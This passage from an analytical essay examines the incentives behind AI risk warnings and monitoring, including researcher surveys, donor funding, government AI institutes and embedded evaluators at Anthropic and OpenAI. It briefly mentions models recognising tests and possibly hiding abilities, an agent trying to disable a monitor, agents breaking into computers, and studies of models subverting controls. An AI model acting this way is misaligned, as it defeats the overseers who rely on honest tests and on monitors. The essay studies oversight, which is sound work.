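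The letter's wording also made it easier to sign. It requested the means to slow AI down without calling for a slowdown, and it didn't mention extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction for many years, called this "softpedaling." He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either recent break-ins by AI agents or the destruction of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate, and worthwhile because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. Like the American estimate of a "serious possibility" that Yugoslavia would be attacked, this group hedging let people with very different probabilities in mind agree on one sentence.

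In 2023 hundreds of experts, including heads of AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, which organised it, explains in *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it kept the statement short to overcome this. But the statement gives no probability, so someone who thought the risk was 1% could sign it as readily as someone who thought it was 50%.

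### Academics and past hype

Academics have their own reasons to avoid predictions. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher traces them to the "AI winters," periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. Academics responded by emphasising rigorous results and avoiding speculation. An academic who predicts disaster may remind colleagues of researchers who once predicted that thinking machines were imminent. So academics may hold back for much the same reason as climate scientists, who associate good science with restraint.

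This caution discourages optimistic forecasts as well as alarming ones, and it may matter less than it used to. The essay adds that describing AI's dangers no longer requires much speculation, because AI can already do so much. Some researchers now say that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before."

Academics may also depend on AI companies for research money, computing power or their next job. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, about three quarters of them at universities or research organisations. A majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. A professor who needs a company's money has a reason not to criticise that company, but less reason to avoid the subject of extinction, since the heads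 of several AI companies bring it up themselves.

### Who pays for safety research

Much of the money for AI safety work outside AI companies comes from a few donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million in 2025, more than six times as much as Longview Philanthropy, another large donor. In 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to give $1 billion and Longview $350 million.

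A safety organisation that loses Coefficient Giving's support will struggle to replace it. Coefficient Giving funds this work because it considers AI dangerous, so an organisation that concluded the danger was small would weaken its own case for another grant. Its staff might also have to change careers.

It's hard to tell whether grants depend on what researchers conclude. Donors who want to prevent a catastrophe have reason to pay for accurate estimates, because they waste money if they worry about the wrong thing. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI, and some winners argued that dangers it took seriously were very unlikely. That counts against the idea that it rewards only alarm, though a prize for one essay is a weaker incentive than years of salary. A better test would follow researchers who publicly revised their estimates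 of the risk up or down, and compare how often each group had its funding renewed.

The donors' interests are also mixed. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind another safety funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but planned to give $250 million in 2026. An advocate might therefore please a donor by warning about superintelligence but worry about annoying the same donor by criticizing a particular company. These facts don't show that the donors have punished such criticism.

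Kokotajlo has faced both kinds of pressure. At OpenAI, he stood to lose a fortune by criticising the company. He then founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he could now lose donors and attention if he decided the danger was small. According to Alexander, he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. He held alarming views before he had donors to please. After the employees' letter of July 2026, he published forecasts that were substantially more optimistic about how the world would respond.

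### Surveys of researchers

Most people who publish research on AI don't work for safety organisations, so their opinions are a useful check on the advocates'. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Alexander cites this survey, reporting that over half put the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

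If alarm were mainly a way to sell AI, researchers in industry should be more alarmed than academics. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the overall median was 5% on most versions of the question about existential risk, and the *FAQ* on its surveys reports medians of at least 5% for both industry researchers and academics. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the share was about the same in industry and academia. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. Neither survey suggests that working in industry makes researchers more alarmed, but both combine every kind of company, so they can't show what people at OpenAI or Anthropic think.

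The 3% figure is compatible with the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues because the two surveys used different questions. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name the "one thing" that most worried them. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction might still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The answers do show that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry. Slightly more of them named hype (5.1%) than existential risk (3.4%).

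Both surveys could mislead if people with certain opinions were more likely to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who began the survey, and they analysed responses from only about 4% of the people they invited. Grace's team heard from 15% in 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in that survey because he objected to the framing of its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many others refused for the same reason, the results would exaggerate researchers' concern.

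AI Impacts argues that this effect is small. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," and it paid people to respond. In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than humans gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. Only about 10% of respondents were particularly interested in the subject. If the share was similar in 2024, and all of these respondents put the risk at 10% or more, removing them would reduce the share giving such estimates from just over half to about 44%.

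The wording of a survey question may affect the results more than who replied. AI Impacts cites another study in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X." Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than when researchers asked for a percentage. AI Impacts doubts that this would happen with AI researchers, and notes that only one study has found it. Still, if changing the format can change answers that much, many people may not have a definite probability in mind.

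Opinions may have changed since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

People also choose which groups to join. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at a Harvard event on AI risk put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before hearing the speakers, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. (The researchers' median was 5%, but some gave very high numbers, which raised the average.) The audience was more worried because worried people were more likely to come, not because anyone had paid them to be alarmed.

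Safety organisations also tend to recruit people who already share their concerns. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 researchers think catastrophe is likely, and a safety organisation hires 50 of those 100. All 50 will agree, and all may be sincere, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond the fact that 10% of researchers hold this view. The staff of AI companies are a selected group too, because researchers who think building advanced AI is reckless are less likely to apply.

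### How much a motive should matter

A person's motives affect how much their claims about AI should persuade a listener, as with any biased source, but motives can't make those claims false.

The table uses invented numbers for a safety advocate who is inclined to warn and an AI company founder who is inclined to reassure. The listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular AI system is dangerous.

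| Who says what | Chance of saying it if the system is dangerous | Chance of saying it if it is safe | Listener's new probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate warns | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Advocate reassures | 5% | 20% | 3% |
| Founder reassures | 80% | 95% | 9% |
| Founder warns | 20% | 5% | 31% |

If founders gain from alarm, as some critics believe, a founder's warning is less surprising than assumed in the table and should count for less. The critics would then have to give more weight to a founder's reassurance.

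Yann LeCun's AI company would be worth less if governments decided that AI was too dangerous to build, so his reassurance about extinction deserves as much scepticism as an advocate's warning. Like Amodei, he can reply that he held his view long before he founded his company, although he was then working for Meta, which also develops AI. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism toward anyone with a political or financial stake in a technology they are assessing, which includes researchers in firms who think the public worries too much.

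A speaker's motives matter much less when listeners can check the claim. Coxon told Axios that AI models now detect when people are testing them, and outside researchers can check that with experiments. They can't check his claim about what executives told him in private, so it matters a good deal that he gave up his shares before making it.

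## Pressures on government monitors and outside evaluators of AI

Before a developer releases a new AI model, outsiders can check most claims about the model only if the developer lets them test it. Government institutes, nonprofits and security firms do this testing. They don't sell the models and, unlike developers' employees, they seldom have shares to lose. But a developer that dislikes their conclusions may refuse to let them test its next model.

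### Whom the government bodies answer to

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and publishes some of its results. Developers give it early access voluntarily, and it can't block a release. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose minister answers to Parliament. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models by agreement with developers and works on voluntary standards. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which answers to the commerce secretary.

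The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, and a company can challenge its fines in court.

The governments that run AI monitors also want AI to make their economies grow. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it presented the change as a way to "unleash growth" and announced an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services. The United States renamed its own institute that June and added the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

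The three bodies probably expect different kinds of blame. If criminals shut down a hospital using a model that the British institute had tested, people would ask why the institute hadn't warned them. But it could reply that it had no power to stop the release, and the developer and the minister would share the blame. The AI Office can't make that excuse, so it has more to fear from a miss. It also has more to fear from a false alarm, because a company that loses sales as a result can sue.

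CAISI has most reason to worry about false alarms when the model is American, and it risks little by warning about a Chinese one. In 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and the commerce secretary praised the report. But the American government doesn't always protect American companies from alarm. In June 2026 it limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

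### The cost of a miss and the price of access

A missed danger could cost the public far more than a needless warning. In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, estimated that it cost the country £1.9 billion. Suppose a warning would lead 10,000 organisations to spend £5,000 each on security, or £50 million in total, and that this would prevent one such attack. The warning would be worth giving if the attack were otherwise more than about 3% likely.

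Depending on a developer for access can raise that threshold even for a monitor who cares only about the public. Suppose a miss does 9 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, so the public wants a warning once the probability of harm reaches 10%. Suppose also that any unfavourable report, right or wrong, makes the developer less willing to share its next model, and that this does the public 2 units of harm because a later danger goes undetected. The monitor should then wait until the probability reaches 30%. If losing access did 9 units of harm, the monitor should never warn.

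A monitor in this position would warn too little even if it were neither timid nor corrupt. The AI Office should face less of this pressure than the other two because it has the legal power to demand access, though its staff may still learn more from a company that cooperates willingly.

### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. The institute had planted weak points in its earlier networks for models to find, but it planted none in this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

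| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and stated in its introduction that the results therefore don't reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

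These conditions protect the institute from an accusation of hype by narrowing its claim without making it vague. Anyone with the same network and model could repeat the test and disprove the claim if it is false. Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the model's true success rate under those conditions were below about 78%. Switching off the safeguards makes the institute less likely to miss a real danger, since a criminal might get around them or steal the model.

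But a company director can't tell from the result how likely it is that somebody will use such a model to break into her network this year. The British government had acknowledged this kind of gap in June. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the National Cyber Security Centre, describes tests in artificial environments as giving only a limited understanding of the real world.

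It is also easy to leave out the conditions when reporting a test result. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote on X that the models "blew through" the tests and that he and his colleagues had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer." His post, as Constantin quotes it, mentions neither the missing safeguards nor the setup error. People who saw only the post would have gotten a more alarming message than people who read the institute's account.

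The report supported the "Critical" ratings that OpenAI had already given both models, starting with GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026), so it doesn't show that the institute would contradict a developer on which it depends. Publishing a calmer result, or an alarming one about a model that OpenAI considered safe, would have been a harder test of the institute's independence.

Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, was slightly more reassuring about GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI was. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware but none of the hardest, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a "meaningful risk" to real systems but had not successfully attacked fully hardened targets. It also thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing. The thanks may have been deserved, and Irregular's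 choice of targets may explain why its assessment differed from OpenAI's, so neither is evidence that Irregular was trying to please its partner.

### Warnings that also reassure

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). It added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

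The alarming part was about the number of attacks and the reassuring part was about their type, so both can be true, and combining them need not be an attempt to avoid blame for either error. Together they imply that organisations should take ordinary precautions sooner. The main weakness is that "marked" could mean a rise of 20% or 200%. About a week later, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience straight away. It had new evidence by then, so its more urgent tone doesn't imply a new fear of blame.

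American officials gave a vaguer reassurance about encryption. Around the start of December, they urged organisations to replace their current cryptography faster because of unpublished discoveries, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat," according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026).

The two messages are consistent. Replacing encryption takes years, so it can be sensible to start long before anyone is likely to break it. But the reassurance rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It would still be true if spies could read a few valuable messages today, or if everyone's messages would become readable in three years. Keeping the discoveries secret may be necessary to avoid helping attackers, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether the officials were warning too much or too little.

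That same week, NIST said it remained confident in its standards for quantum-resistant encryption after Anthropic published a new attack on related systems. NIST had a reason to reassure people because it was judging its own standards, but a separate panel of cryptographers had also found that the attack did not break them. The panel expected the attack to improve.

### METR's access to Anthropic

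Outside evaluators have less authority than government bodies but sometimes see more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a six-person team from METR, the nonprofit that catalogues incidents involving AI agents, had started receiving "employee-like access." Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The company can't veto the team's reports, but it can require the removal of information in certain narrow categories.

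Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Partly for this reason, Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that they have friendships with AI company employees of a kind that would disqualify an accountant from auditing a firm. METR itself discloses these social ties and says it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff.

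METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for money. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for these risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR relies on donations. If its donors worry about AI, as seems likely, it may lose more of their support by missing a danger than by exaggerating one. So its donors and the companies that give it access may push it in opposite directions.

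Anthropic thinks evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR can be financially independent, but operational independence is much harder because an evaluator that loses access can't evaluate much.

METR's record with Anthropic gives some evidence that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that revealed little about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR wider access, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship.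 But AI companies were then under heavy public pressure to give outsiders access, and Anthropic might react differently to a report that hurt its sales.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR could compare the two versions only because it had access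 to the private one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is plausible, since evidence of how a company speeds up its research could help rivals. But readers have to trust METR's conclusion that the risk was low without seeing most of that evidence, and if the conclusion proves wrong, METR will share the blame for reassuring them.

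### The four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to subvert their developers' controls.

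| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the evaluators examine | Models in training, testing and internal use | A handful of models and selected tests of their behaviour |
| What OpenAI can ask them to remove | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What else they can't publish | What employees tell them, unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently | Results about models that only OpenAI uses |

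Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies its computing power, approves its staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Goodfire is closer to a contractor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication.

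The rule about employees reduces false alarms but increases misses. If an engineer tells Apollo that a model tried to disable a monitor, the story may be a misunderstanding, and checking it first would protect everyone. But if OpenAI declines to confirm a true story and Apollo can't find other proof, the public won't hear the story, because Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined.

Transluce's rule against publishing results on unreleased models could hide more dangers from the public. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. If Transluce finds a similar danger in an internal model, it can tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but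 can't publish the result.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. The evaluators do have the right to describe many of these limits, a right that earlier evaluators often lacked. Readers who know what an evaluator couldn't examine are less likely to assume that it found no problems just because it reported none.

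### A record that would show which way monitors lean

Perhaps no one has counted AI monitors' hits, misses and false alarms. Without such a count, claims that monitors warn too much or too little are inferences from what the monitors stand to lose.

To make such a count, researchers would need a list of every model that a monitor tested, including those that led to no warning. Before each model's release, the monitor would have to record what harm it expected, by when, and with what probability. Someone else would later record whether the harm happened. The list should also show who controlled the monitor's access and what the developer removed from the monitor's report.

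A short list of a monitor's past warnings would show little about its accuracy. If a monitor gives ten warnings of separate harms, each with a 10% chance of happening, there is about a 35% chance that none of them will happen, even if the monitor is perfectly calibrated. With 30 such warnings, that chance falls to about 4%. Warnings can also prevent the harm they describe, for example by persuading a developer to add safeguards, and a simple count of false alarms would wrongly include those warnings.

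Forecasts of model capabilities partly avoid both problems, because tests can settle such forecasts within months and a warning seldom changes the result. De Zoete said he and his colleagues had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer, which implies that they underestimated how fast models were improving. If the institute recorded when it expected a model to break into each new network, a few years of tests would show whether it usually underestimates their progress.

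Researchers could also study how depending on developers for access affects what evaluators publish. METR has tested some models, such as DeepSeek's, without the company's help, but comparing those results with its reports on American models would be unfair because the models differ. It would be better to have two evaluators test the same model, one given access by the developer and one that got access another way, and compare what each wrote in private with what it published.

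## Can the incentives be repaired?

A record of a monitor's forecasts can show whether it tends to warn too much or too little. If funders also judged the monitor by that record, its staff would have a reason to forecast honestly. Other proposed reforms would set the warning threshold in advance, protect advisers from prosecution, let people report mistakes without punishment, or penalize forecasters for their errors. These reforms can conflict, because a change that reduces over-warning may increase under-warning.

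### Scoring many forecasts

An agency that judges its analysts by one famous success or failure will often reward luck. It could instead judge them by their Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome over many forecasts, where lower is better.

Suppose an analyst believes a coup is 10% likely. The last column shows the average score she can expect if that probability is correct.

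| She says | Score if there is a coup | Score if there is no coup | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

She does best by saying 10%. In general, an analyst who believes the probability is p and says q can expect a score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and she can't change it. The second is her penalty for misstating her belief, and it is zero only if q equals p. The penalty for exaggerating a danger is the same as for understating it by the same amount. Scoring also discourages vagueness, since nobody can score the word "could," but it can't correct a bad threshold for sounding a siren.

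For rare events, the penalty for exaggerating is tiny. A forecaster who believes the chance of a disaster is 0.1% but says 1% has exaggerated tenfold, yet adds less than 0.0001 to her expected score. If her employer would dismiss her for failing to warn of a disaster, such a small penalty won't keep her honest. Her employer would also need a very long record to detect the exaggeration.

Contests weaken the incentive to be honest in another way. Suppose 100 people compete to give the most accurate forecast of one event, and 99 of them say 10%. If the last contestant also believes 10% and says so, she gets a hundredth of the prize. If she says 9%, she has a 90% chance of winning all of it. Even saying 11% would give her a 10% chance of the whole prize, so almost any small lie gives her higher expected winnings than the truth.

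*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes related problems on websites where the public competes at forecasting. Competitors have a reason to hide information from one another and, if the website ranks them by average score, to avoid difficult questions. A forecaster with an average of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Many of the dangers the public most needs to hear about are in that range. An agency can avoid these problems by giving everyone the same questions and paying them for their scores, not their rank.

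Tetlock and Mellers proposed in 2011 that intelligence agencies score the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts and use the results to test whether training and staff appraisals improve it. Politicians who consider misses much worse than false alarms could ask for a score that gives misses more weight, but they would have to defend the weights in public instead of pressing analysts for higher estimates.

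An agency should use such weights to decide when to warn, not to decide what analysts earn. If it scored analysts by counting errors nine times as heavily when the event happened, an analyst who believed the chance was 10% would get her best expected score by saying 50%.

Tetlock and Mellers also recommended adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. For example, officials who are 90% confident that China's aims are defensive might agree to drop to 75% if its navy became more aggressive than they had forecast. Tetlock and Mellers understood why agencies might reject their proposals. Scores would expose mistakes, prediction markets might do better than the analysts, and critics who accepted an invitation to compete might win.

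The tournament that Friedman and colleagues later used to study rounding began that year and ran for four years. A team led by Tetlock and Mellers won it. About an hour of training in probability made forecasters roughly 10% more accurate. The top 2% of forecasters, known as superforecasters, mostly kept their lead in later years, so their success was not just luck. The tournament showed that people can measure and improve the accuracy of political forecasts. But the volunteers had no careers at stake, so it did not show that scoring would overcome an official's fear of an inquiry.

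Tournaments are less useful for dangers that are decades away. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked superforecasters and specialists to debate threats to humanity. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

The short-term questions had clearer results. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated its progress, but the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on such questions and their beliefs about extinction.

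### Agreeing on a threshold in advance

Even if an honest scientist says that an eruption is 10% likely, somebody still has to decide whether that is enough to evacuate a city. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, worked out a rule for the towns around Mount Vesuvius in Italy. It needs three numbers:

- **The cost of leaving.** A three-month evacuation costs about €8,000 per person.
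- **The value of a life.** The authorities had offered families €30,000 to move away permanently, or about €8,600 per person. Each resident had roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implied that a life was worth about €860,000. Marzocchi and Woo rounded this down to €800,000.
- **The lives saved.** If the volcano erupted, about 10% of residents would owe their lives to the evacuation.

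For every 1,000 residents, an evacuation costs €8 million and, if the volcano erupts, saves 100 lives, worth €80 million. Evacuating is therefore worthwhile if the probability of an eruption is above 10%.

Marzocchi and Woo calculated when officials should resist any temptation to wait for the next bulletin in case the danger passes. When the danger is as likely to rise as to fall, officials should evacuate at once if waiting would leave more than an extra 10% of residents in place when the volcano erupted. Around Naples, where traffic could block the roads, a delay of a day or two might leave that many behind.

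The rule mainly addresses under-warning. In rehearsals near Naples and Auckland, some volcanologists tended to wait until an eruption was fairly likely, and Marzocchi and Woo point out that no scientist wants to cause a false alarm without full evidence. But a fixed threshold would also restrain a mayor who wanted to evacuate at a 1% chance of eruption for fear of prosecution. If the eruption never came, officials could show an inquiry how they had reached their decision. Marzocchi and Woo argued in an earlier paper, *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (2007), that setting rules in quiet periods lets people examine the science beforehand and reduces the pressure on scientists in an emergency. Papale (2026) likewise recommends testing decision procedures and explaining them to the public while a volcano is quiet.

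A precise threshold can still rest on debatable numbers. The €30,000 offer shows what the authorities would pay, not what residents thought their safety was worth. If a life is valued at €4 million, the threshold falls from 10% to 2%. A fixed threshold also moves the pressure from the decision to the estimate, because a volcanologist who fears a false alarm can say 8% instead of 12%. Agencies that adopt thresholds therefore also need to score the estimates against what happens, which is difficult for eruptions because they are rare.

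Low thresholds also produce many false alarms. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, applied a computer model to old earthquake recordings from Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014. They estimated that closing the summit whenever the model's score passed a set level would have reduced losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms in 2013 and 2014. But the estimate assumes that hikers would have kept obeying the closures after those false alarms, and the recordings cover only one eruption.

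Closures may cost one group money while protecting the lives of another. Ardid and colleagues note that at Whakaari in New Zealand, tour operators would lose income from every false alarm, while visitors and guides would face most of the danger from a missed eruption. These groups may want different thresholds for closure. Compensating the operators wouldn't reduce the total cost, but it might help the groups agree.

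AI companies also have thresholds, which are the capability ratings that trigger stronger safeguards. The companies set these themselves, but the public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. Suppose safeguards cost a company $50 million and would prevent a disaster that would cost the company $100 million and society as a whole $5 billion. The company would want the safeguards only if the disaster was more than 50% likely, while society would want them if it was more than 1% likely.

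Companies can also change their own safety rules when they become burdensome, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to halt training unilaterally. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their policies and justify important changes, but lets them set the thresholds. Regulators could instead agree on thresholds with hospitals, banks and others at risk before a model exists. A threshold based on a test, such as breaking into a particular simulated network in half of all attempts, would be harder to fudge than one based on "significant" help with making a weapon, though a model that recognises a test might hide its abilities.

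### Protecting good-faith advice

Fear of prosecution can push advisers towards over-warning, so some governments have tried to reduce that fear. In June 2026 Italian ministers proposed an amendment to a civil protection bill. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ddl protezione civile*, the amendment would exempt volunteers, authorities and civil protection workers from criminal liability for negligence if they had followed official guidelines and good practice. In urgent work they would be liable only for gross negligence. Nello Musumeci, the minister for civil protection, said the aim was to restore people's peace of mind without excusing anyone from acting carefully.

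Parliament passed the law on October 21, and President Sergio Mattarella signed it the next month. Sky TG24's *Legge su protezione civile, Mattarella firma ma muove rilievi* (2026) reports that he considered its exemptions too broad, warned that other professions might demand the same treatment, and asked for consistent principles across the criminal law. The law protects volunteers, civil protection workers and public administrators, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Scudo penale alla Protezione civile*. A seismologist who advises officials doesn't clearly fit any of these groups, even though the L'Aquila trial made scientists' liability famous.

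Evidence from medicine suggests that protection from lawsuits can reduce excessive caution. For many years, American service members could not sue military hospitals for malpractice, but their families could. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that the hospitals treated patients who couldn't sue about 5% less intensively, with no measurable harm to their health. Auditors, however, missed more borderline bankruptcies once they became harder to sue.

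Legal protection for officials who miss a disaster raises their warning threshold, whether or not it was too low. Suppose an official considers a missed disaster 99 times as bad for herself as a false alarm, and so warns when the probability of disaster reaches 1%. If legal protection reduces the ratio to 24, she warns at 4%. This helps if the public wants a warning at 5%. But if a dam is failing above a town and the public wants a warning at 0.5%, her threshold was already too high, and the protection raises it further.

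Critics also worry that such laws protect officials who carelessly reassure the public. The guidelines would partly determine whether the Italian approach protected an official who told people there was "no danger," as one did before the L'Aquila earthquake. Guidelines could protect advisers who state a probability, explain the evidence and describe sensible precautions, but not those who give unfounded reassurance. Guidelines that protected any cautious-sounding statement would encourage vagueness.

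### Reporting without punishment

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about their approach to Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it.

The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA usually waives the penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

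People have submitted more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that they will report problems when they have little to fear. But this doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how common a mistake is.

A similar system could reduce under-warning about AI. In the earlier example, a company was better off hiding an incident if the chance of exposure was below 40%. If confidentiality cut the blame for reporting from 10 units to 2, that threshold would fall to 8%.

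The protection would be harder to provide for AI workers, however. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing a name from a report usually hides who made the mistake. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a detailed report could easily identify the company and perhaps the engineer. An aviation regulator can also waive the penalty pilots fear most, but a regulator's promise would not be enough for AI employees, because they have more to fear from their employers, who control their jobs and shares.

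Confidential reporting suits near misses better than actual break-ins. If an agent tries to disable a monitor during a test and fails, other developers need to know how it happened but may not need to know whose agent it was. When an agent breaks into a government's computers, as OpenAI's did in Australia, the victim needs to know at once who was responsible. A voluntary system should therefore add to compulsory notification, not replace it. A body with no power to punish developers should run the system, as NASA does for aviation, and the embedded assessors at AI companies could encourage staff to use it.

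### Making forecasters pay for errors

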